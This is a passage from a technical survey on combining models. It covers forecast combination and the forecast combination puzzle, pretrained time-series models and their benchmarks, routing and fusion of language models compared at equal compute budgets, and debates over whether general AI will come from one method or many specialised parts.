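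M6 ran for a year from 2022 and used 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, entrants estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the group. They were predicting outcomes that had not yet happened, whereas the hidden values in M4 and M5 already existed. Only about a quarter of the teams beat a benchmark that assigned 20% to every fifth. Combining and pretraining can't help much when a series' past contains so little information about its future.

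### The forecast combination puzzle

FFORMA learned its weights from 100,000 series. A forecaster with only one series usually does better combining forecasts without learned weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts that James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after repeatedly finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. This is puzzling because a sophisticated method can also produce equal weights, so it should do at least as well.

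Suppose two forecasters have mean squared errors of 100 and 110, and the average product of their errors is 60. By the formula given earlier for two models, an equal average has a mean squared error of (100 + 110 + 120) ÷ 4 = 82.5, well below either forecaster alone. The best possible weight for the first forecaster is

w* = (110 − 60) ÷ (100 + 110 − 2 × 60) = 0.556

and it gives an error of 82.2. So averaging gains 17.5 over the better forecaster, and perfecting the weights gains another 0.3.

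Nobody knows w*, so it has to be estimated from past errors. For any other weight w,

error(w) = 82.2 + 90 × (w − w*)²

where 90 is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. If the weight comes from a least-squares fit to n past forecasts, its variance is about 82.2 ÷ (90n). Multiplying by 90 gives the expected cost of estimation, about 82.2 ÷ n. With two years of monthly forecasts the cost is 3.4, and the "optimal" combination has an expected error of 85.6, worse than the 82.5 from equal weights. The estimated weights would start to win after about 300 months, or 25 years.

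The answer changes if the forecasters differ a lot. If the second forecaster's error is 200 instead of 110, equal weights give an error of 105, which is worse than using the first forecaster alone. The best weights give 91, and fewer than ten past forecasts are enough to make estimating those weights worthwhile.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits this explanation to Smith and Wallis (2009). It is convincing, and it gets stronger with more forecasters because there are more weights to estimate. Conditions can also change after the weights are fitted, making them less suitable. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that the usual tests of forecast accuracy generally can't detect a difference between estimated and simple weights, because uncertainty in the underlying models swamps the effect of the weights.

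The puzzle doesn't fully apply to tables. Greedy ensemble selection on a table of 10,000 rows has 10,000 held-out predictions to learn from, whereas a company forecasting monthly sales may have only 24. FFORMA got round this shortage by learning from other series.

### One model for every series

Pretrained forecasting models borrow it on a much larger scale. Like a tabular foundation model, such a model trains once on a large collection and then forecasts a new series in a single pass, with no fitting. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and trained on more than a trillion time points. As Jain and Sen (2026) describe in *TimesFM-3*, the model cuts each series into patches of 32 consecutive steps and rescales them. Attention layers then alternate between attending back along one series and attending across related series at the same moment. The model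 receives blank patches for the future, plus any covariates whose future values are known, such as planned promotions. It fills in all the blanks at once and gives nine quantiles for each step.

Its main rivals include Amazon's Chronos-2 (2025) and Toto 2.0 from Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems. Three benchmarks matter most. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks and mostly tests forecasts made from a series' own past. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues' *fev-bench* (2025) has 100 tasks, more than 40 of which include covariates. TIME uses 50 datasets chosen because they are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

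*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) compared single pretrained models on all three in September. The errors below are CRPS, the average pinball loss over the nine quantiles, scaled so that the seasonal naive forecast scores 1. Skill is the percentage by which a model's typical loss is below the baseline's.

| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval error | fev-bench skill | TIME error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
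| TimesFM-3 | 331 million | 0.456 | 48.7% | 0.536 |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.474 | 46.7% | 0.555 |
| Toto 2.0, largest | 2.45 billion | 0.476 | 44.4% | 0.539 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.485 | 47.3% | 0.556 |

TimesFM-3 led everywhere, but by small margins. The largest Toto model fell behind on fev-bench because it did badly on tasks with covariates, where its skill was 38.8% against 47.0% for Chronos-2.

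A simple selector would also gain little over always using TimesFM-3. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) scores six pretrained models on eight structural groups of series. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in six groups and was within about 1% of the lowest in the other two. An oracle that chose the best model for each group would lower the average error by 0.2%.

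### Combinations of pretrained models

Averaging still helps. *TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) took the median of the forecasts from three pretrained models, Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex. This ensemble ranked first among the reproducible entries on GIFT-Eval and cost about $24 to compute.

In June 2026, Datadog's researchers combined ten pretrained models using FFORMA's method, in which boosted trees set the weights for each forecast from summary features of the recent past. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri et al., 2026) reports that this combination, Toto 2.0 FnF, ranked first on GIFT-Eval by every measure, with a tie on one. The five Toto models together received 39% of the weight, and Chronos-2 received 32%. A single Toto model, fine-tuned on data that included the benchmark's own training series, came second on average rank. A month later, *RacineCast-1* reported first place for a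 fixed blend that gave 55% of its weight to Toto 2.0 FnF and the rest to three single models.

Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, show in more detail where the gains come from. Their system ranked third of 130 in September. For each of the 97 tasks, a fixed table assigns one fine-tuned model, an equal-weight blend, or whichever model or blend wins a contest on recent history. They chose equal weights because of the combination puzzle, and put their effort into choosing which models to blend.

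| System | Average rank over 97 tasks |
|---|---|
| Contest on recent history, used for every task | 38.0 |
| Best single model in the pool | 33.8 |
| Full system | 19.4 |

Choosing by recent history alone was worse than always using the best single model. The full system beat an oracle that picked the best pool member for each task on 37 of the 97 tasks, but was more than 10% worse on 30. These ranks exaggerate the improvement. The full system differs from the contest on only 70 tasks, where the median gain was 2% in MASE, so on a typical one of those tasks an improvement of about 2% moved it up about 26 places.

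AutoGluon takes the same approach for people who don't want to build their own pipeline. It combines statistical methods, boosted trees and pretrained models. When its forecasting module came out in 2023, it beat a range of individual methods on 29 datasets. The 2026 release added Toto 2.0 and beats the previous version 65% of the time. The release notes don't compare it with TimesFM-3 or any other single model, so they don't show whether the combination is still worth running.

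### Can the benchmarks tell the leaders apart?

Forecasting leaderboards don't answer this question very well, because they can't reliably separate closely ranked models. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated that GIFT-Eval's 28 independent datasets can reliably detect only differences in average rank of about 6.8 or more. Adjacent models in the top ten typically differ by 0.9, and the whole top ten spans 11. The order also depends on which other models are entered. In mid-October, TimesFM-3 and ChakraTS swapped second and third place on fev-bench when an unrelated model was added.

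They also compared GIFT-Eval's entries by average error relative to the baseline, a score that other entries can't affect. Seventeen entries, including TimesFM-3, were statistically tied for the lead on this measure, compared with only three by average rank. Nine of the top ten entries had no code for reproducing them, so a company that wants a forecast next week has good reason to start with TimesFM-3.

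How people run a model can matter more than which one they choose. When Sikder and Pillutla cut the history given to four open models to 512 steps, the error of TimesFM-2.5 and of the first Toto rose by 15%, more than the 12% spread of error across the top ten.

Contamination is a bigger worry in forecasting than with tables, because tabular foundation models can train entirely on artificial data, while most forecasting models also use real public series, which may include the test data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a survey of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 of these forecasting models, in which only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. Toto 2.0's results are reassuring, since its base models never trained on public series and still led the single models on GIFT-Eval in June. *Foundation or Formula?* also repeats a complaint that evaluations tend to use badly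 tuned classical methods as baselines instead of the kind of combination that wins competitions. Nobody seems to have run a well-built FFORMA of classical methods against the 2026 models on fresh data, so the size of the advance over M4's methods is uncertain.

### A table model that forecasts

A time series can also be written as a table, with a row for each time step and columns for its position, the day of the week, the month and any covariates. The values are known for past rows and blank for future ones, and a prior-data fitted network fills in the blanks as it would in any other table. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that TabPFN-TS-3, a version of TabPFN-3 specialised for forecasting in this way, ranked second on fev-bench in May 2026.

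Four months later, TabPFN-TS-3 had dropped to eighth among single models in the comparison by Meyer and colleagues, though it was fifth on the tasks with covariates, where a problem looks most like an ordinary table. That same month, Prior Labs reported that its newer general model, *TabPFN-3.5*, beat the specialised TabPFN-TS-3 on fev-bench without any fine-tuning on time series. But the seven single models ahead of TabPFN-TS-3 in Meyer and colleagues' comparison were all built for forecasting, so designing a model around the structure of a time series still seems worthwhile.

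Forecasting results mostly match those on tabular data. In both, pretrained models have displaced methods fitted to one dataset at a time, choosing a single method from the data's features gains little, and averaging a few good models usually gains something. Combinations have held up better in forecasting, however. AutoGluon lost first place on TabArena partly because newer single models were better than its members. The models combined in Toto 2.0 FnF, RacineCast-1 and TW3Cast also predate TimesFM-3, yet combinations still held the top ten places on GIFT-Eval after TimesFM-3 was released. Some of their advantage comes from fine-tuning on the benchmark's training series, which TimesFM-3 did not have. A fair comparison would fine-tune TimesFM-3 in the same way, then measure how much the other models add to it.

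## Does combining or routing language models beat the best one?

Several language models working on one question usually use several times as much computing as one model answering once, so a fair comparison gives the single model the same amount of computing. In such comparisons, combinations beat the best language model much less often than the headline results suggest, and most of the wins are by only a few points.

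A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and is then trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. It is the clearest case of a general learner. It uses the same parameters to translate contracts, write software and answer medical questions, and a user switches tasks by changing only the request. It isn't equally good at everything, though, as Czarnecki's test on tables showed.

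Many companies offer language models at very different prices, and each model does better than the others on some tasks. Customers can therefore treat the models as a portfolio. Routing sends each request to one model, as in algorithm selection. Fusion sends each request to several models and merges their answers, as in an ensemble.

### Why a mixture of experts is one model

Many language models also look like collections on the inside. In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in producing every token, which is a word or part of a word. Trask compares this to a librarian who reads every book before answering a question about chess (*Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, June 2026). A mixture-of-experts network avoids most of this work. Some of its layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small gate scores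 the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. Mixtral, which Mistral AI released in December 2023, has eight experts in each layer and runs two for each token, using about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters.

Trask's comparison of the experts to sections of a library explains the saving in computation well, but it wrongly suggests that each expert covers a subject. Mistral's researchers found that Mixtral used nearly the same mixture of experts for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific preprints, and a slightly different one for mathematics problems. The gate chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so one sentence passes through many experts, and no expert could answer a request alone. Developers train the gate and all the experts together, on the same data and with the same loss. The result is a single learner that skips part of its computation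 and has no more inductive biases than an ordinary network of the same design.

### How a router chooses

A router works outside the models and treats each one as a finished product. Most routers follow the same steps.

1. A small network called an encoder turns the text of the request into several hundred numbers, so that similar requests get similar numbers. These are the features.
2. A predictor estimates each model's chance of answering correctly. The simplest predictor finds the most similar past requests. If a model answered 16 of the nearest 20 correctly, its estimate is 80%.
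3. A selector weighs each estimate p against the model's cost c and picks the highest score.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the score as

score = (1 − λ) × p − λ × c

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the user cares about cost. The table applies it to three invented models, with costs relative to the most expensive.

| Model | Estimated chance of success | Relative cost | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
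|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.275 |
| Large | 90% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 | −0.05 |

The router picks the large model when cost doesn't matter, the medium one at λ = 0.2 and the small one at λ = 0.5.

A cascade sends a request to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one only if the answer looks doubtful. According to vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026), which describes an open-source router, the cascade can judge this from the probabilities the cheap model gave to its own words or from a separate check of the answer.

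Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a cascade from GPT-5-nano, which scored 74.8%, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 92.1%. The cascade measured confidence by how far five GPT-5-nano answers agreed. On held-out questions, it was 11 points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions to Opus at the same total cost. When Chen added noise until the confidence measure was no better than chance, the advantage fell to about one point.

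### How much of the oracle's lead routers capture

*RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a public platform for comparing routers, with questions from many subjects at several levels of difficulty. Each router on it chooses from its own set of models, so a high score may come from good routing or from good models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the research routers the same models. One of its tests used 20 small models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores, from which the closed gap can be calculated.

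| Method | Average accuracy | Closed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | below 0 |
| RouterDC | 61.3% | −28% |
| Best single model | 68.0% | 0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% | 10% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% | 14% |
| Avengers | 71.9% | 17% |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1% | 22% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 100% |

Four of the five routers beat the best single model, by two to four points. One of the four, MODEL-SAT, scored almost the same as Avengers. No router did as well as picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight. Li and colleagues suspect that the routers mostly learn to distinguish broad kinds of task, such as mathematics and code. Avengers does this by sorting requests into clusters, without training a neural network.

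The other test used 13 leading models from 2025, of which GPT-5 was the best. At its best setting, the strongest router was 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms. The largest cost saving at equal accuracy was 31.7%. Several routers failed to match GPT-5 at any setting. The commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many firms' models, scored 24.7% lower than GPT-5, although it chose from its own, larger pool of models.

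Lu, Zhang and colleagues then ran 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that progress had stalled. The top five methods differed by 0.22 points on average. A method that looks up similar past requests averaged 76.95%, against 77.01% for the best method. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Good routers often disagreed, in some pairs on as many as 70% of requests, but each router won roughly as many of those requests as it lost.

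Most of the shortfall came from hard requests. On Lu, Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark of nine models, requests that at most three models could answer made up 14% of the total but 65% of the gap to the oracle. The routers kept choosing the strongest model overall, although the models that could answer these requests were spread more evenly across the pool. Training on 302,000 requests instead of 23,000, with a larger encoder and fine-tuning, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points. Lu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text of a request contains too little information about which model will fail on it. They suggest letting routers see part of a model's attempt, a kind of information that cascades already use.

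Some of the oracle's lead is probably luck, as it was for the small tables and randomised solvers in earlier comparisons. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) compared five versions of one image-and-text model that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The oracle appeared to lead by 0.113, but randomly redistributing the versions' answers produced a lead of 0.096.

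Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested for luck by asking each model every question ten times and counting the model as correct only if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and 93% of the gap remained. Run-to-run luck is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between different models, though the test doesn't rule out a model that guesses the same lucky answer every time.

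Routers gain even less when the strongest models mostly agree. Chen trained routers on a mixture of questions for 15 models from 2026. The best single model scored 90.1% and the learned router scored 90.6%. The router closed 9% of the gap, with an interval from −67% to 50%. A router that predicted the best model's name directly did much worse than using one model throughout. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of every model's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the strongest model for every question.

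Routing is therefore more useful for saving money than for raising accuracy. For example, *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark that adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. The cost figures leave out the developers' time, and the method needs a reliable way to tell successful runs from failed ones.

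### The router in GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router to send each request to either a fast model or a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Within a week there was a backlash from users, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes and brought back the older GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

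In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan, but kept it for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, released shortly after the launch. The share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

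The routers in LLMRouterBench saved money by sending easy requests to cheaper models, whereas OpenAI's router sent more requests to expensive models because few people had been choosing them. OpenAI said that free and Go users preferred ordinary chat, and that it might bring the router back for free users when the technology improved. Withdrawing the router also meant that these users' messages were no longer passed to models designed to handle distress when they showed signs of it. The figures measure use, so they don't show whether the router gave people better answers.

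### Mixture-of-Agents and repeated samples

Essays can't be averaged like numerical forecasts, so fusion needs other ways to combine answers. If the answers are short, such as a number or a letter, a program can take a vote. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a vote can also use several answers from one model, a method called self-consistency. For longer answers, another model call has to combine the candidates into a final version.

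In 2024, Junlin Wang and colleagues built Mixture-of-Agents, which combines answers from several language models. In their main version, six open models answer the request, each then reads all six answers and writes a new one, and one model combines the new answers into the final reply. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the system scored 65.1% using 13 model calls per request. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, scored 57.5% with a single call.

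In 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues made the missing comparison with Self-MoA, which takes repeated samples from the strongest model in the collection and has that model combine them. Self-MoA beat the mixture of different models by 6.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, and by an average of 3.8 points across three tests of knowledge, mathematics and code reasoning. According to Chen's summary of their explanation, mixing models increases diversity but lowers quality, so it helps only when the models are about equally good.

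### Giving the single model the same budget

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) extends the equal-budget requirement to cases where budgets can't match exactly. A combination's advantage over a single model counts as a gain only if the single model used at least as many resources. If a single model did as well or better with no more resources, the combination gained nothing.

Debate shows why the accounting matters. Suppose K copies of a model answer a question, then read each other's answers and reply again, for T rounds in total. If each copy reads only the previous round's answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

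K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the share of a call's tokens that belong to the answer instead of the question. Five copies debating for two rounds make ten calls, but if questions and answers are equally long (r = 0.5), they use as many tokens as 20 independent answers, because the copies spend so many tokens reading.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies the rule to earlier results by Choi and colleagues, covering 14 pairs of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a two-round debate among five copies raised this to 71.5%. But a vote over the five copies' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate used more computing than the vote and was about three points less accurate.

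Across nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, systems of communicating agents also scored lower than single models that took several samples or had a matched budget, by 4.2 points on average. Such systems had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those gains disappeared when the single model could sample repeatedly. The agent systems scored lower on average than these stronger baselines in eight of the nine studies and higher in the ninth, which the audit puts in a separate category.

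A discussion can lower accuracy when most copies start out right. Suppose that in each round a copy with a wrong answer switches to the right one 20% of the time, and a copy with the right answer switches to a wrong one 10% of the time. If 80% of the copies start out right, the round corrects 4% of the copies and misleads 8%, so accuracy falls to 76%. With these switching rates, debate helps only when fewer than two-thirds of the copies are right at the start. The copies also all read the same question, so their messages give each other no new evidence. Debate could help more if each agent had different documents, but in an experiment that tried this, it still scored below chance on questions with four options.

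Systems given the same reasoning budget may not do the same amount of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with a chain of agents, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions that require combining several facts. With a requested budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent scored 55.1% and the chain 50.7%. With 100 tokens, the chain scored 46.2% and the single agent 33.3%. But at that setting the chain wrote an average of 527 words of visible text, compared with 138 for the single agent, so it probably won by doing more of its reasoning outside the budget.

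Combining extra samples from one model doesn't always help. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information into hierarchies. Combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra changed its score by −0.2 points with one method and +0.5 with another, while using three times as many tokens. An oracle that picked the best run for each task would have added 4.5 points. The runs differed in quality, but they contained nothing the combining step could use to identify the best one.

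### The fusion products of 2026

In June 2026 several companies turned fusion into a product that customers can call like a single model. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a trained model that receives the request, chooses models from a pool of leading ones, instructs them and combines their work. Sakana offers a fast version and a slower one that uses more models. The vLLM project built similar functions into its open-source router, and writes that "a router can make the model better".

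The most useful numbers are those OpenRouter published for its own product, Fusion. Fusion sends each request to a panel of models that can search the web. A judge model lists where their answers agree, conflict or leave gaps, and another model call writes the final reply. Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reports results on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in which a judge model scores each answer against about 39 criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel.

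| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Kimi K2.6 + DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8 + Opus 4.8 | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 | 67.6% |
| Opus 4.8 + GPT-5.5 + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% |
| Fable 5 + GPT-5.5 | 69.0% |

Fusing Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 raised the score by 8.8 points over Opus alone, but fusing Opus with itself raised it by 6.7. About three-quarters of the gain came from making more calls and combining the results, and mixing in a different model added the other 2.1 points. Even that may overstate the benefit of mixing, because GPT-5.5 alone scored slightly higher than Opus alone, and OpenRouter gives no result for GPT-5.5 fused with itself. It also gives none for Fable 5 fused with itself, so the 3.7-point gain over Fable 5 alone has no equal-budget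 comparison. The score for Fable 5 alone covers only 93 of the 100 tasks, because its content filters blocked the rest.

Each model had a fixed allowance of searches and other tool calls, so a panel of two had about twice the allowance of a single model. Thomas suggests that Opus 4.8 would have scored higher with a larger allowance. The strongest result for fusion is therefore that the panel of three cheaper models came within a point of Fable 5 at half the cost. Such comparisons are hard to make for a fused system sold under a single name because, as vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) points out, the name hides which models took part.

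Trask goes much further and argues that no single company's model will ever lead in capability again. Different models make different mistakes, so combining them cancels some of the errors. Whenever a company releases a stronger model, others can add it to the combination, making it stronger too. As evidence, Trask cites OpenRouter's table and his own experiment, in which a combination beat the leading models on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

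The second step of this argument is sound but incomplete. With enough data to fit the weights, a combination should do about as well as its best member, so adding a new model to it should at worst produce a tie. But the new model's owner can also sample it many times and fuse the results, and in the OpenRouter table this alone brings most of the gain. A permanent lead for mixed systems would have to come from the rest of the gain, which arises because different models make different mistakes, and it would have to persist when one model is much better than the others. Trask does not compare the combination with a single model given the same number of calls. One reader of the essay pointed out that a company could also forbid customers to combine its model with others.

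### How often models make the same mistakes

Chen reports that Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models on multiple-choice questions and found substantial correlation between their errors. The correlation was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same provider. Chen found a similar pattern in 15 models from 2026, tested on a mixture of subjects. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within one company and 0.46 between companies. Using models from several companies therefore reduces shared errors only a little.

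These pairwise correlations don't determine what a whole collection of models can do. Suppose models A, B and C answer the same four yes-or-no questions. The table shows which models get each question wrong in two cases.

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | none |
| Oracle's accuracy | 75% | 100% |
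| Majority vote's accuracy | 75% | 25% |

In both cases, every model is right half the time and every pair shares exactly one error, so the correlations are identical. Yet voting helps in one case and hurts in the other, and only one case includes a question that every model gets wrong, which even an oracle router would miss.

Chen therefore measures how often all the models are wrong together. A router, vote or cascade returns an answer that at least one member gave, so its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus this rate. A model that writes a new answer after reading the others could in principle exceed that limit. The results come from up to 67 models from mid-2026.

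| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | Oracle | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

On the mathematics questions, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 language models would fail the same question 2.1% of the time. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high, though this figure is based on only 17 questions. Some problems seem to be hard for every current language model, regardless of who trained it.

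The perfect score on science is partly due to the multiple-choice format, since at least one of 52 models will usually pick the right answer from a few options. When Chen asked the models 79 of the same questions without the options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Much of the routing literature uses multiple-choice benchmarks, which may therefore exaggerate how much an oracle could add on the open questions that people usually ask.

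Majority voting among models of unequal ability tends to do worse than the best model alone. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the vote scored 2 points below the group's best member on the mixed questions and 10 points below it on a harder set, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

The result changes when the models are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three samples from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated samples of the same model. The mixed group won by 2.7 points on average and was ahead in all 60 random splits of the data. On competition mathematics, where different models' errors were more alike, its advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

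This advantage is close to the 2.1 points that mixing added in OpenRouter's test, and it is the best evidence that combining different language models gives a benefit that repeatedly sampling one model can't. It also qualifies Self-MoA's result, which came from less evenly matched models.

A few studies report larger gains. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compares groups of agents that use three different models with groups of the same size that use only the best one. The mixed group of eight had its largest lead, 14.28 points, on a test of formal logic. Extra calls don't explain this result, since both groups had the same number of agents, but the test covers one narrow subject. *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that a mixed group beat its strongest member, Hermes-4-405B. However, the group had extra rounds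 of criticism and combination that the single models did not, so the budgets were unequal.

Choosing models for their differences can make a combination slightly better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the 200 groups of models that scored highest on a measure of diversity with groups of equal ability. By majority vote, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more correct ones on nine. The differences could be small, as on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, where the diverse groups gave 0.7 more correct answers per 100 questions.

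On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, and they left 5.5 more questions without a majority answer. They would be a poor choice for someone who needs the highest score. For a hospital or a law firm, where a confident wrong answer can do more harm than none, disagreement between models could be worth the lower score as a signal to ask a person.

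## What does this suggest about the route to broadly capable systems?

Routing requests and averaging forecasts are narrow jobs, but the same question arises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could do most of the mental work people do. Would AGI come from one learning method with enough computing power, or from many specialised parts working together? The main positions in this debate date from between 1986 and 2025, and the people who hold them disagree less than their slogans suggest.

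### The case for one general method

The best-known argument for general methods is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which starts from the falling price of computing. Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so the only way to improve a system is to build in what they know about the problem. This helps for a while, but much more computing power arrives within a few years, and the built-in knowledge makes the system harder to scale up. In chess, programs that relied on human understanding of the game were overtaken by programs that relied on massive search, one of which beat the world champion in 1997. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He predicts that it will continue, and advises developers to build in only methods that can discover structure for themselves, chiefly search and learning.

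The essay is an argument against hand-built knowledge and doesn't address how many algorithms a system should contain. Greedy ensemble selection also relies on search and learning, and it benefits from extra computing because it can draw on more models. Accepting the whole argument therefore doesn't rule out using AutoGluon. The essay does count against hand-picked parts, such as SATzilla's 48 features or FFORMA's nine forecasting methods.

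The computer scientist Pedro Domingos went further in *The Master Algorithm* (2015), whose central hypothesis is that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data. Domingos sorts researchers into five schools, which learn by inferring logical rules, training neural networks, imitating evolution, updating probabilities, or comparing new cases with similar old ones. Each school is best at one kind of problem, and the master algorithm would handle them all. As evidence that one algorithm might be enough, he points to the brain's outer layer, the cortex, which looks much the same throughout. When experimenters connected ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part learned to process images.

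Domingos considers bagging, boosting and stacking effective but shallow, because they combine the outputs of models and leave the learning algorithms separate. He wanted to merge the algorithms themselves, and offered Markov logic, a language of logical rules with numerical weights, as a first step.

### The case for many parts

Marvin Minsky took the opposite view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a very large number of simple processes, or agents, none of them intelligent alone. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder calls on another called Add, which calls on others to find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky thought that intelligence comes from the variety of these agents, not from a single principle. He also adopted Seymour Papert's idea that children develop partly by finding new ways to manage the skills they already have, which is like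 improving the selector in an algorithm portfolio.

Sutton agrees that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated, but he concludes that researchers should stop trying to design them and instead let a general method find them.

A later argument for many parts is more about engineering than psychology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes the ability to learn from competence. Even an ideal general learner would be good only at what it had spent time and data on, so a general learning algorithm doesn't by itself produce a generally able system. Most knowledge also comes in loosely connected blocks. Organic chemistry and financial management, for example, have little to do with one another, so different systems can learn them in parallel, and merging the daily work of a chemist and an accountant would bring almost no benefit. A single system that did both jobs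 would have to reproduce the division of labour inside itself, where its developers would find it harder to inspect.

Drexler therefore expects broad ability to take the form of a growing collection of AI services. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers some of them. To match a request to a service, a program would turn both into lists of numbers and pick the service whose list is closest to the request's, much as language-model routers do. He mentions algorithm selection as an established field relevant to this problem. If no tile covers a request, a slower service that uses more resources builds a new system to handle it. In his view, a collection that could always do this would be a general intelligence, without needing a single all-purpose agent.

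In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind build on this work with a scenario they call "patchwork AGI". They start from three observations: current models have uneven skills, the strongest models cost too much for most tasks, and new standards let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) find and use one another. A company will often prefer a cheap specialist that is good enough. As such agents multiply, a network of them might be able to do what no member can do alone. AGI might then arrive without a clear date, or quite suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for assigning the work. They argue that safety research, which mostly assumes a single powerful system, should prepare for this scenario because it is plausible, though they don't claim it will happen.

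The paper's example is a financial report. One agent coordinates, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. These agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single model with all the tools could also write the report. The previous section's comparisons at equal budgets give reason to doubt that the team would do better. The paper also notes that most models could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. Leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single agent compares better with a team than it did a year ago.

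### How many methods, and how many products?

Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the number of learning methods from the number of trained systems, since either number can be one while the other is large.

| | One trained system | Many trained systems |
|---|---|---|
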